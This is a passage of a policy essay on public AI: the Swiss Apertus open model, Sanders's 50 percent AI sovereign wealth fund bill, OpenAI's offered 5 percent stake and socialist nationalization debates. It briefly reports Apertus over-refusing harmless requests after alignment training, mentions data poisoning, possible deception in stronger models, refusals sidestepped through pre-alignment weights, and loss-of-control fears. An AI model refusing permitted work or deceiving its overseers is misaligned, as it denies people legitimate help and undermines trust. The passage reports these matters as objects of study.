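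Running a model also costs money after it is trained. Tan and colleagues call published weights "inert" because most people have neither the chips nor the skills to run them. At two bytes per weight, the larger Apertus model takes up 140 gigabytes, more than a single 80-gigabyte H100 can hold. Renting two H100s at the price assumed above would cost about $44,000 a year and serve only a modest number of users. The small model needs about 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. Tan and colleagues therefore want public money for running models, training them further and learning from how people use them, as well as for the initial training.

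Switzerland has begun to do some of this. CSCS runs Apertus 1.5 as a service for Swiss academics, and an organisation called Public AI offers it to everyone through a free chat website (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). Learning from users is harder. Companies can improve their models by studying what millions of customers ask, but Ticino chose Apertus so that its documents would never leave the building. The next version, due in 2027 according to the project's roadmap, also has to compete with other research for time on Alps. Apertus already uses a significant share of the country's public compute, and Lavrovsky admitted that not everyone agrees with the allocation.

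### Full openness, for and against

Safety researchers can look for where a behaviour came from if they have a model's training data and saved copies from each stage of training, as well as its final weights. Xu and colleagues noticed that during the stages meant to align Apertus 1.5 with the project's published charter of values, the model became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Because they released copies from before and after those stages, anyone can investigate what went wrong, whereas with a closed model only the company could.

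Hernández-Cano and colleagues also added synthetic text to the training data so that researchers could study memorisation and data poisoning, in which someone inserts material to corrupt a model's behaviour. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside assessment by an accountability research group in Dublin, scored the project's public summary of its training data in several categories. The document itself got 87 percent for transparency and 84 percent for usefulness, but its general information got only 48 percent for clarity.

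However, findings from Apertus may not hold for stronger models. If skilled deception, for instance, appears only in models that can plan much better than Apertus, the openness of Apertus won't help anyone study it. This is a good reason for a government to want its own frontier model, but full openness becomes dangerous at that level of capability.

Nobody can recall published weights. Users must accept a usage policy before downloading Apertus, which helps the project send them updates but does little against misuse, because the licence allows them to pass on copies. Someone who dislikes the model's refusals does not have to train them away, since versions from before the alignment stages are also available.

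Misuse by attackers is a minor concern for Apertus because they would do better with Qwen3.5, which is also free. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, the larger Apertus model scored 55.9 percent before its final training, compared with 70.0 percent for the equivalent version of Qwen3.5.

A fully open frontier model would be riskier because no stronger free model would exist. Publishing it could give attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, before anyone had prepared a defence. Its data and methods would also help every other developer, including foreign governments, catch up, and would probably speed up AI development as a whole.

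Sitaraman and Pascal explicitly leave aside the question of open or closed models, yet their safety argument depends on a closed, classified facility. A government cannot keep a model in such a facility and also publish its weights online. Vincent and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with safety and suggest different degrees of transparency, with public audits where full disclosure would be unwise. A state could, for example, publish its test results and a description of the data, and let approved researchers study the weights at a secure site. Those researchers would then need the state's permission, much as they now need a company's.

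## Public shares in AI companies: Sanders's 50 percent and OpenAI's 5 percent

Unlike projects such as Apertus, a public shareholding would affect private AI companies' profits and decisions. Two plans for one reached Washington in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a law that would transfer half of every large AI company to public ownership, including voting rights. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares and wants its rivals to do the same. President Donald Trump has not endorsed either plan in detail, but he said in June that making the public a partner "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

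### How the Sanders bill would take half

*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* previewed Sanders's plan in early June, and he released the Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June. The bill would require each company to pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough for the Treasury to hold half of all the company's shares immediately after payment.

That wording settles what a "50 percent tax" means. If a company with 100 shares issued another 50, the public would hold 50 out of 150, or a third. To give the public half, it has to issue 100. In general, a company with *S* shares that wants to hand over a fraction *p* of itself must create

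new shares = *pS* ÷ (1 − *p*)

A company with 100 existing shares would have to issue 100 new ones to give the public a 50 percent stake, or about 5.3 to give it 5 percent. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right think tank, uses the same calculation. With a 50 percent public stake, the old shareholders keep all their shares, but each share is a claim on a two-hundredth of the company instead of a hundredth. The company receives no money for the new shares, so a company worth $400 billion is still worth $400 billion, and the private owners' part of it falls to $200 billion.

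After the first payment, a company must give the Treasury one new share for every share it issues to investors or staff, although Sanders calls the tax one-time. A company that underpays owes enough shares to raise the public's stake to 60 percent.

Sanders's bill would give the Treasury half of each class of a company's stock. Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to issue the Treasury a second Class F share, to match the founders', and a second Class T share, to match the trust's, regardless of the company's charter. The government could then deadlock with the founders on ordinary votes and with the trust over who sits on the board.

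### Who would pay, and the forced separation

The tax applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips and related hardware, advanced robotics or AI services. "AI services" covers developing, distributing or selling any model that took at least 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, the tax would therefore cover Nvidia and, probably, many landlords of large data centres and makers of industrial robots.

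Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell much besides AI, so the bill would break them up. Within 90 days of enactment, a covered company would have to stop running any other kind of business, lending to one, sharing a director with one or entering a joint venture with one. A company in another line of business could not hold a covered company either, which, read literally, would bar a retailer such as Amazon from keeping its Anthropic shares.

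Ninety days is very short, since large corporate break-ups usually take a year or more and Google runs search and AI on much of the same infrastructure. The drafting also leaves a gap. One clause imposes no tax until the separation is complete, but the next imposes it by the deadline at the latest, on a separated company that may not exist yet.

### The commission and its votes

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would appoint its seven members, subject to Senate approval, from lists of candidates. The Senate majority leader would write the lists for four seats: the chair and the members for labour, AI expertise and public safety. The Speaker of the House would write the lists for the other three: the vice-chair and the members for fund management and privacy.

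In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the names for the seven-member commission as bipartisan. No more than four commissioners may belong to one party, but the minority's leaders don't write their own list. The majority must consult senior members of the minority for most seats, but not for the chair or vice-chair. If one party held Congress and the White House, it would choose all seven commissioners.

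Commissioners would serve five years, could not own shares in AI companies and could not work for one for five years after leaving. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose proposed tax on AI companies' shares Sanders took up, compare this arrangement with the Federal Reserve in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. The protection against removal may be weaker than they hope, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has cut back similar limits on the president's power to remove officials at other agencies.

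The bill gives the commission five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The commission must vote the public's shares, publish its votes every quarter and put as many directors on each board as those shares allow. The directors may pursue the five goals even when this costs the company money, and other shareholders cannot sue them for it. An ordinary public pension fund does not have this freedom because it owes its members a good return.

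Sanders promised the public "equal representation" on company boards, but half the votes could give it more than half the seats. Many small shareholders never vote, so at a company without a dominant owner, a 50 percent block would win nearly every election. If the founders controlled the other half, the vote would be tied.

### Where the $1,000 would come from

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion. The bill allows Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's market value each year, on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing. Divided equally among about 342 million people, that gives

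$7 trillion × 0.05 = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 342 million ≈ $1,020 each

If a 50 percent stake in the companies is worth $7 trillion, together they must be worth $14 trillion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so half of it would supply only about 6 percent of the fund. Most of the fund's value would have to come from chip makers and the AI arms of the technology giants, even though speeches about the fund focus on OpenAI and xAI.

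The fund also could not turn its shares into cash for payouts, because the bill bars any payout that would require selling them. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends but conceded that many AI firms make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because the private half of the shares earns the same dividend. The S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in 2024. OpenAI's part would be $42.6 billion a year, and Lichtenberg reported that its internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

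Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the fund regularly sell some shares, and think its stake is large enough that it would keep its influence. But selling 5 percent of the holding every year would shrink a 50 percent stake to below 50 percent in the first year and to about 30 percent in a decade. They also mention borrowing against the shares, which would let the government pay people before the companies earn anything. The risk is that the government would still owe the money if the shares later fell.

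Both Sanders and OpenAI cite the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund holds over $89 billion. Splitting 5 percent of that equally would give each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 people about $6,000. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, because legislators spend most of the fund's yearly payout on ordinary state services. Sanders's bill leaves Congress the same choice, so $1,000 is closer to a maximum payment than a guaranteed one.

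### OpenAI's 5 percent

OpenAI published its own version in April 2026 in a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It proposed a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI brings. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's free-market attack on both plans, lists other ideas in OpenAI's paper, including wage supports and benefits that follow workers from job to job.

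Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration privately in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. By June 2026, officials were debating what to do with any shares they got. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that a 2025 law created, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund.

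The Financial Times reported the 5 percent figure at the start of July. Altman's idea was for every leading American developer to put that share of its stock into a single fund modelled on Alaska's. OpenAI's contribution would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. If the fund paid out 5 percent of that each year, it would distribute $2.13 billion, or about $6 a person. If every company in Sanders's $14 trillion gave 5 percent of its stock, the annual payment would still be only about $100 a person.

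| | Sanders bill | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Public share | 50 percent | 5 percent |
| Method | Compulsory tax in new shares | Agreement, probably with a law to back it |
| Companies | All with over $200 million in AI sales | Leading American developers, if they agree |
| Votes and board seats | Yes | None announced |
| Value | About $7 trillion | $42.6 billion from OpenAI |
| Yearly payment per person at 5 percent | About $1,000 | About $6 |

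Neither plan had visibly advanced by early December 2026. Roll Call judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill lapses when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. OpenAI and the White House have announced no terms. In July, Axios said in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) that the talks were very preliminary and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not agreed to take part, although Anthropic has proposed national wealth funds that own stakes in AI.

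The Trump administration doesn't necessarily need OpenAI's plan to become a shareholder. In August 2025 it took a 9.9 percent stake in the chip maker Intel in exchange for grants Intel was due under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American chip factories. It paid $20.47 a share, or $8.9 billion in all, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent, though Axios noted that other chip stocks had also risen. The AI developers have no comparable grants to convert, so the government would need another legal way to acquire their shares.

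### A tax or a taking

The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The law professor Ilya Somin believes the Sanders bill would do that. Stock is property, and he thinks seizing half of it would still be a taking even if the government called it a tax. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) adopt his argument in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank where all three work. If the courts agreed, the government would owe the shareholders something like $7 trillion, about what it spends in a year, and the plan would fail.

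Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that Congress has the power to tax and need not collect in cash. They rely on a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to rebuild its oyster beds. The Court reasoned that Maryland could demand the shells because it could have demanded their value in money.

The oyster case answers the objection to the form of payment well, but it helps much less with the objection to the size. Maryland took a tenth of the empty shells and left the packers their oysters, whereas Sanders would take half the business and half the votes. But the Supreme Court has very rarely treated a federal tax as a taking, no matter how heavy the tax. Issuing new shares may also help Sanders a little, since nobody would have to surrender existing shares, though each share would lose half its value.

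A second constitutional rule may matter as much. Congress must divide any "direct" tax among the states according to population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a few companies in California and Washington State. Courts treat a tax on owning property as direct, but usually not a tax on an activity. That is presumably why the bill calls its levy an excise on "systemically important AI activity". But the amount owed depends on how many shares the company has, not on how much AI work it does, which weakens that description. The tax has no close precedent, so nobody can be confident how the courts would rule. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also praise the tax for giving the public power over the companies as well as revenue, which gives opponents a reason to say that raising money is not its main purpose.

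The legal dispute reflects a disagreement about who owned the wealth in the first place. DeHaven points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the state already owned or controlled. Sanders answers that human knowledge is also a public resource, and a more valuable one than oil. The analogy is loose because the state can own an oil field and sell the right to drill there, but much of the text in a training set belongs to particular authors. A fund that pays every citizen the same amount would not compensate those authors specifically. The analogy works better as a moral argument for sharing the wealth than as a claim of prior public ownership.

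### Owning and regulating at once

A government that owns shares in AI companies loses money when it passes a rule that lowers their value. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which gives Washington a reason to want the company to grow. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who advocate a public option, expect a government that owns shares to clear away regulations, suppress competition and encourage the use of AI whether or not it is appropriate. On Schneier on Security, they warn that the shares in oil companies held by Norway's sovereign wealth fund have made the country slower to act on climate change and have done little to make the companies greener.

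Norway is a more complicated example. Its sovereign wealth fund, worth over $2 trillion, invests only abroad and seldom owns more than a few percent of any company. The government's main interest in oil lies outside the fund, in the fields themselves and in its 67 percent of Equinor, the national oil company. Norway has kept drilling, as Schneier and Nathan Sanders would predict, but it has also taxed carbon since 1991 and leads the world in the share of new cars that are electric. If anything, the fund shows how a state can own shares without this conflict of interest, by holding small stakes in thousands of companies that it mostly doesn't regulate, whereas Bernie Sanders proposes public ownership of half of a few dozen domestic companies.

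The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* offers another reply, although it too calls the 5 percent a bad bargain. Britain earns a lot from taxes on fossil fuels and still promotes electric cars, and governments that tax cigarettes also restrict them. The objection would also apply to the taxes that Schneier and Nathan Sanders prefer, on data centres' energy use or the tokens that models process, because that revenue would grow with the industry too. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, which gives it a bigger interest in OpenAI's success than a 5 percent stake would, if OpenAI ever becomes profitable.

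A shareholding still differs from a tax in two ways. The government can tax whichever companies succeed, but its shares would be in the companies that are large now, so it could lose money if a new rival overtook them. Share prices also react to a proposed rule at once, years before the rule affects tax receipts. If a safety law cut the value of the covered companies by a tenth, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person. If the government held only 5 percent of OpenAI, a fall of a tenth in that company's value would cost each person about 60 cents. Owning shares therefore creates a conflict of interest, but its strength depends heavily on the size of the stake.

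Defenders of public shareholdings say the critics ignore democracy. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, ask whether the public will get any say in how a handful of companies remake work and public debate. They criticize Trump's deals for skipping debate on that question, and point to Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel as companies where public ownership has limited the movement of jobs abroad. But the German state of Lower Saxony had a fifth of Volkswagen's votes and seats on its supervisory board while the company cheated on diesel emissions tests, and American regulators, who had no stake in the company, forced it to admit the cheating in 2015.

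Among critics on the right, Huddleston and DeHaven fear that a government with votes in an AI company could influence what the company's chatbot tells people or gain access to what users type into it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style social control. The quarterly record of votes in Sanders's bill would reveal some government influence, but not a private phone call from a commissioner to a chief executive. Its annual report on directors' activities may also omit confidential company information.

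### What a voluntary stake might buy

OpenAI may want something in return for its offer. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call such deals a form of corruption, in which the companies give Trump shares and he holds back regulation. They expect the public to get nonvoting shares under a contract that this president or the next could cancel. Huddleston and DeHaven oppose almost everything else that Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose, but they also doubt that the deals are voluntary. The federal government buys from AI companies, investigates them for antitrust violations and influences their energy supply, so no company negotiates with it on ordinary market terms.

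If OpenAI's shareholders gave away 5 percent of the company, they would recover their loss once its value rose by only 5.3 percent (1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.053), or about $45 billion. A big defence contract, a lenient rule on releases or an implied promise of rescue might plausibly be worth that much. Under Sanders's plan, the company would have to double in value before its old owners recovered their loss, so a favour could hardly repay them. But the government would collect half of any increase, which would give it a much stronger motive to grant favours unprompted.

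The rescue may be the most valuable of these. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make money. Lichtenberg called a stake in such loss-making companies "a bailout in a blazer". Sanders's bill bans using the fund for rescues, but Congress could still use other money, and it would be under pressure to do so if every voter's payment depended on the companies.

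There is little evidence so far on whether companies win favours by offering the government a stake, and it is mixed. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign. Two weeks later the government had a stake in Intel, and the administration has backed the company since. OpenAI had been discussing a stake for more than a year when, in June 2026, the government got it to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, so the offer had evidently not freed it from government intervention. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour, which is an informed opinion but not proof of a bargain.

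If every developer gave a 5 percent stake to a common fund, as Altman has suggested, the government would have no special reason to favor OpenAI, but it would have more reason to protect all the contributing developers from newcomers. A deal with OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to favor that company, and reported talks have concerned only this kind of deal.

### Dilution and investment

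Investors who lose half of a company today may refuse to finance the next one. The American Action Forum expects government shareholdings to "poison the well of innovation", and some analysts told The Center Square that Sanders's bill would drive AI companies abroad. The bill would keep taxing a company that reincorporates in another country if the old shareholders still own most of it, or if it is still run from the United States and does significant business there. It can do much less about companies that start abroad.

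The rule on later share issues is more damaging to investment than the initial tax, because it applies to every new investment that a company pays for by selling shares. After the initial tax gives the public its half, a company that builds a profitable data centre still earns money for its remaining private owners, and they cannot undo the tax by refusing to build.

Take the $400 billion company after the tax, with $200 billion in private hands. It sells new shares for $20 billion to build a data centre that is worth what it cost, so the company is now worth $420 billion. The Treasury must still hold half, which is now $210 billion. The new investors will not pay $20 billion for less than $20 billion worth of shares. That leaves

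$420 billion − $210 billion − $20 billion = $190 billion

for the old private owners, who have lost $10 billion on an investment that broke even. For them to recover their $200 billion, the company would have to be worth $440 billion, which means the data centre would have to be worth twice its cost.

Borrowing avoids the problem because the public, as half owner, then shares the cost as well as the gain. A profitable chip maker could also reinvest its earnings. Developers that lose money are less able to do either, so the rule would be hardest on the companies that Sanders talks about most. It would also make paying staff in shares expensive. Congress could exempt shares sold for cash at the market price, but the public's stake would then gradually fall below half.

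The $200 million threshold also creates a problem for start-ups, because a company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing while one with $201 million would owe a 50 percent stake. Some would presumably stay small, sell up or divide their business before reaching the threshold, although the bill counts companies under common control as one. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a law at least gives companies predictability, which they lack when officials can restrict a model without warning. That is a fair point about Trump's approach, but a company that can predict a tax may still limit its growth to avoid it.

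### Whether the commission could slow a company down

Sanders wants the fund to give the public some control over AI as well as money. When he announced the bill, he said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", and he told reporters that this was where he went further than Altman. On paper, the commission has much of the power it would need to do this. Public safety is one of its goals, its directors may put that goal ahead of profit, and shareholders cannot sue them for doing so.

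The effect of the votes would depend on the company. Executives decide when to release models, and boards seldom vote on individual ones. Where the commission in effect controls the board, it could replace the chief executive or require the board's consent for a release. Where founders hold the other half of the votes, the commission could block a merger or a new share issue by forcing a tie, but executives could keep releasing models under their existing authority.

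A fund that owned half of every developer would also profit from some safety measures that a single company's shareholders would reject. In the earlier example of two rival companies, shareholders skipped a $1 billion safety test that would have saved them $4 billion on average, because it would also have sent $8 billion of business to the rival. The fund would pay half the cost of the test, $0.5 billion, and gain half the saving, $2 billion. It would lose $4 billion on one company and make it back on the other. The fund would come out $1.5 billion ahead, so it would have reason to support the test even if its only goal were financial return.

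The bill may forbid the commission to use this advantage. It bars votes at competing companies that coordinate their competitive conduct or have "the effect of coordinating" it. AI companies compete largely on release dates, so a court could well strike down a vote to hold back models at both OpenAI and Anthropic for three more months. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban on directors who all serve the same goals, and fears that common ownership would weaken competition across the industry. People who want development to slow have reason to worry that the ban would work, because the bill makes no exception for safety measures. The commission could then only hold back companies one at a time while their rivals went ahead. Even without the ban, its votes would not bind Chinese developers.

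If the commission demanded enough dividends to pay everyone $1,000, the companies would have far less to spend on chips and training, and development might slow considerably even though nobody had voted to slow it. The commission could instead wait until the companies had grown enough to cover the payments, but then it would need them to keep growing. Sanders's office takes the second approach when it says rapid growth could eventually pay for health care, education and housing.

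Voters would come to rely on the payments as well. In Alaska, Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full oil dividend, and Alaskans have fought over its size almost every year since. Five-year terms would give commissioners some protection from that kind of pressure, but would not protect the politicians who appoint them. A president who had promised larger cheques could appoint commissioners who wanted faster releases, and they could use the same votes and immunity from lawsuits to push for those instead.

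## Taking over the companies whole: the argument on the left

Bernie Sanders's bill would leave half of every AI company in private hands, and in the summer of 2026 American socialists began to argue about whether it went far enough. Much of the argument ran in Jacobin, a socialist magazine. Some contributors wanted the public to own the companies outright. Others replied that AI would hurt workers whoever owned it, or that Donald Trump's government was the last body that should have it. Supporters of a full takeover have mostly written essays, not draft laws, so many practical questions remain open.

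### The claim that the public built AI

Dustin Guastella, a union official, argues in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* that the companies robbed humanity of its collective work, so the public should own what they made from it. The columnist Ben Burgis also favours nationalization. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* argues that executives who predict their products will wipe out a large share of jobs can hardly call it unfair if the public takes partial ownership of their companies.

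Current Affairs' *The Only Ethical Model for AI is Socialism* argues that private ownership of AI is theft. It compares a chatbot to a language, which nobody owns because everybody made it. It also borrows an image from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who pointed out that friends on a camping trip share their pots and fishing rods without thinking about it. On this view, private ownership of AI is like a stranger telling the campers they have no right to any of their gear, even though they made all of it.

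The argument shows that the companies owe the public something, but not how much. Apertus, the Swiss public model, also learned from the public's writing, but nobody would pay $852 billion, OpenAI's valuation, for it. OpenAI's advantage comes mostly from compute, engineering and data that other developers can't get, though its models would also be worthless without the public's writing. When two ingredients are both indispensable, no formula can divide the product's value between them, so the premise supports a claim to 5 percent of a company about as well as a claim to all of it.

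Guastella's argument about losses is stronger. AI stocks make up about a third of the American stock market, and he thinks a bursting bubble could bring down the whole economy. If taxpayers then rescue the industry, he wants them to own it. A rescue is plausible. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group in Washington, notes that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke in November 2025 of a possible government "backstop", though she soon withdrew the remark.

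The US government has taken ownership of a company in a rescue before. In 2009 it put about $50 billion into General Motors and received roughly 61 percent of the reorganised company, while the old shareholders lost everything. It left managers to run the business and sold its last shares by the end of 2013, losing about $11 billion overall. If it rescued an AI company on those terms, the public would own the company for four years but have very little say in what it did.

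### Taking the companies after a crash

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders don't oppose Bernie Sanders's shareholding proposal outright, but they think there are better ways to reach his goals. In August 2026, on Schneier on Security, they proposed that the United States take over OpenAI and Anthropic entirely and turn them into public agencies if investors give up on them. They think investors could well do so, since business customers are learning to use AI more sparingly, and Chinese and open-source rivals give away models only a few months behind the best. A company can be a bad investment and still be useful, just as a city may want a bus service that loses money.

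Schneier and Nathan Sanders would split each company in two. The part that designs models would become something like a national laboratory under Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion of research and development. The computing operations would become a utility like water or electricity, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what it could charge. The public models would carry no advertising and would be trained only on properly licensed data. The agencies would also drop the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, which they call "fanciful and anti-social", and would limit training according to its cost and its benefit to the public.

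That limit would slow the two agencies, though not Google, Meta or xAI. The plan's timing is a bigger problem if it is meant as a safety measure. A company whose models could do most human work, or design weapons, would probably not be short of investors, so the takeover would be most likely if AI had disappointed and there was less to fear from it. Schneier and Nathan Sanders don't offer the plan as protection against catastrophe, but anyone who wants nationalization for that reason needs a different trigger. Three months after they wrote, investors bought very large amounts of Anthropic's shares.

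The utility would also need data centres, and the AI companies rent many of theirs. *Nationalization* (Case, 2026) cites a Princeton estimate of $8.2 billion for a 200-megawatt data centre. That is $41 billion per gigawatt, about a fifth of the research budget that Schneier and Nathan Sanders mention.

### Seizure without payment

In October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalizing the companies without waiting for a crash. Many readers thought the column proposed a bailout, and one pointed out how much France had paid shareholders in the 1980s. Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners "should get nothing, and consider themselves lucky to get it". The argument is about sovereignty. Its reasoning seems to be that a state gives up part of its authority when it leaves a weapon of mass destruction in private hands, and that it owes the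 owners no more compensation than it would owe a smuggler for a confiscated warhead.

Part of the evidence is a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller disasters lawful. The draft does support the milder complaint that the company is helping to write the rules it will have to follow.

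Contraband is illegal to own, but the companies built their models lawfully and sell them openly. Oligarchs also don't own all the shares. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) raises the question of whether taking even a half share would cost public pension funds and ordinary retirement accounts money, and a full seizure without payment would cost them twice as much. Congress could compensate small savers but not the founders, but the government would then have to pay for those savers' holdings instead of paying Ackerman's "nothing".

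Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the American security state. Seizure would give that state control of the companies' models, and no private owner would remain to refuse its demands.

### Whether ownership would help workers

Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* replies to Guastella that AI is a weapon in a class war. It argues that workers have bargaining power because they know things their employers need, and that investors spend billions on machines that "know things" to get that knowledge more cheaply and keep the savings. A new owner would not change the machines' purpose, so the article calls for a socialist movement against AI itself.

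This argument is persuasive about motives, but it goes too far in treating the technology as fixed. A public owner could refuse to sell systems that replace staff, or could require employers to share the gains through shorter hours. But it might not, because governments are also large employers that want savings to help balance their budgets. In 1984 France's Socialist government planned to cut more than 20,000 jobs at steel companies it owned.

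In Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* (2026), Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, calls Sanders's tax "a reasonable compensatory measure" but thinks shares alone give little control. Her 2024 report, Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, explains why. Google's founders held more than half the votes in its parent company with about 6 percent of the shares. Microsoft invested in OpenAI partly with credits for its own cloud service, so some of the investment came back to it as business. Microsoft also got access to the technology behind ChatGPT months before the public did.

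Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 65 percent of the world's cloud market in 2023. In Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), Rikap compares the cloud to a supermarket where customers can rent software, data and computing but never see the code. A start-up that builds its product on the cloud pays rent for as long as it exists. By her account, a state that nationalized OpenAI and left the cloud companies alone would still have to rent from them. In *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, Tortorici and Scholz (2026) similarly argue that even wise progressive leaders would find that private companies control the conditions they have to work under.

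Rikap is right about start-ups, but a government has powers that they lack. It can regulate what a cloud provider charges, forbid it to cut off service or, with a law and enough money, buy its data centers. Her argument is better evidence that a takeover of the model developers would be incomplete than that it would fail. To complete it, the government would also have to take over much of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

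She also thinks an American takeover would wrong everyone else. People all over the world wrote the training text, and their governments paid for some of the research. Bianet's *Yapay Zekâ İnsanlığın Bir Ürünüdür* (2026), a Turkish translation of her Jacobin article, summarises her view that a national fund makes sense only within a wider international strategy. The $350 billion a year that Sanders hopes to spend would come to about $1,020 per American, or about $43 per person if shared worldwide. Guastella's premise doesn't explain why Americans should get all of it.

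John Case, a former union organiser writing for the Communist Party USA's website, also calls nationalization the wrong frame. Case argues that it could increase competition between states, and wants international control of AI and the energy it uses. Both writers face the problem that the United States has no international body to hand a company to.

### Who would make the decisions

Some socialists don't want officials to have the power that state ownership would give them. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* argues that decisions about AI should come from the people it affects, in proportion to how deeply it affects them, rather than from elected officials. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) says a large government stake is unlikely to serve the public while the very rich have so much political power. It suggests purpose trusts, which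 would hold companies for stated social ends and put profit second. Several trusts could pursue different ideas of what AI is for, though someone would still have to choose the trustees, as Anthropic's own trust shows.

Another approach gives votes to employees. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, calls workers "labor investors" and says they need a critical voice in company decisions for AI to be safe. Germany already requires large companies to have employees on their supervisory boards. In France, a 1983 law gave elected employees up to a third of the board seats at large state-owned companies.

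The difficulty with AI is deciding which workers should vote. The staff of an AI company are a few thousand well-paid people, many with shares in it, while the translators and programmers whose jobs are at risk work elsewhere. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a paper on ways to give employees and the public more say, describes the companies' staff as usually driven by a mission, but that doesn't guarantee they will be cautious. When OpenAI's board, which answered to a non-profit mission and not to investors, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless it took him back, and it did. Giving staff votes would probably have strengthened Altman's position.

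The World Socialist Web Site, run by a Trotskyist party, rejects all of these reforms. It says Trump, Altman and Bernie Sanders are converging on "the fusion of the capitalist state with the AI monopolies", with government as the junior partner. It notes that Sanders praised Trump's June order giving officials early access to the strongest models, and that Altman offered to promote the general idea of public shares. The site calls on workers everywhere to expropriate the technology companies and run them as utilities, with no job lost to AI and a much shorter working week at full pay.

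Its evidence shows that the three men share some interests, but OpenAI's plan and Sanders's are too different to count as one project. The warning about the state is harder to dismiss, and it applies at least as strongly to a complete takeover. The site's own alternative depends on an international revolution, so it is little help in deciding what to do with the next few generations of models.

### Whether the extinction warnings are true

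The left also disagrees about whether AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Sanders calls loss of control a "very real fear". In April 2026 he held a forum with American, Canadian and Chinese scientists. Case reports that the scientists agreed that superintelligence threatens human existence, and differed mainly over whether it is one year away or twenty.

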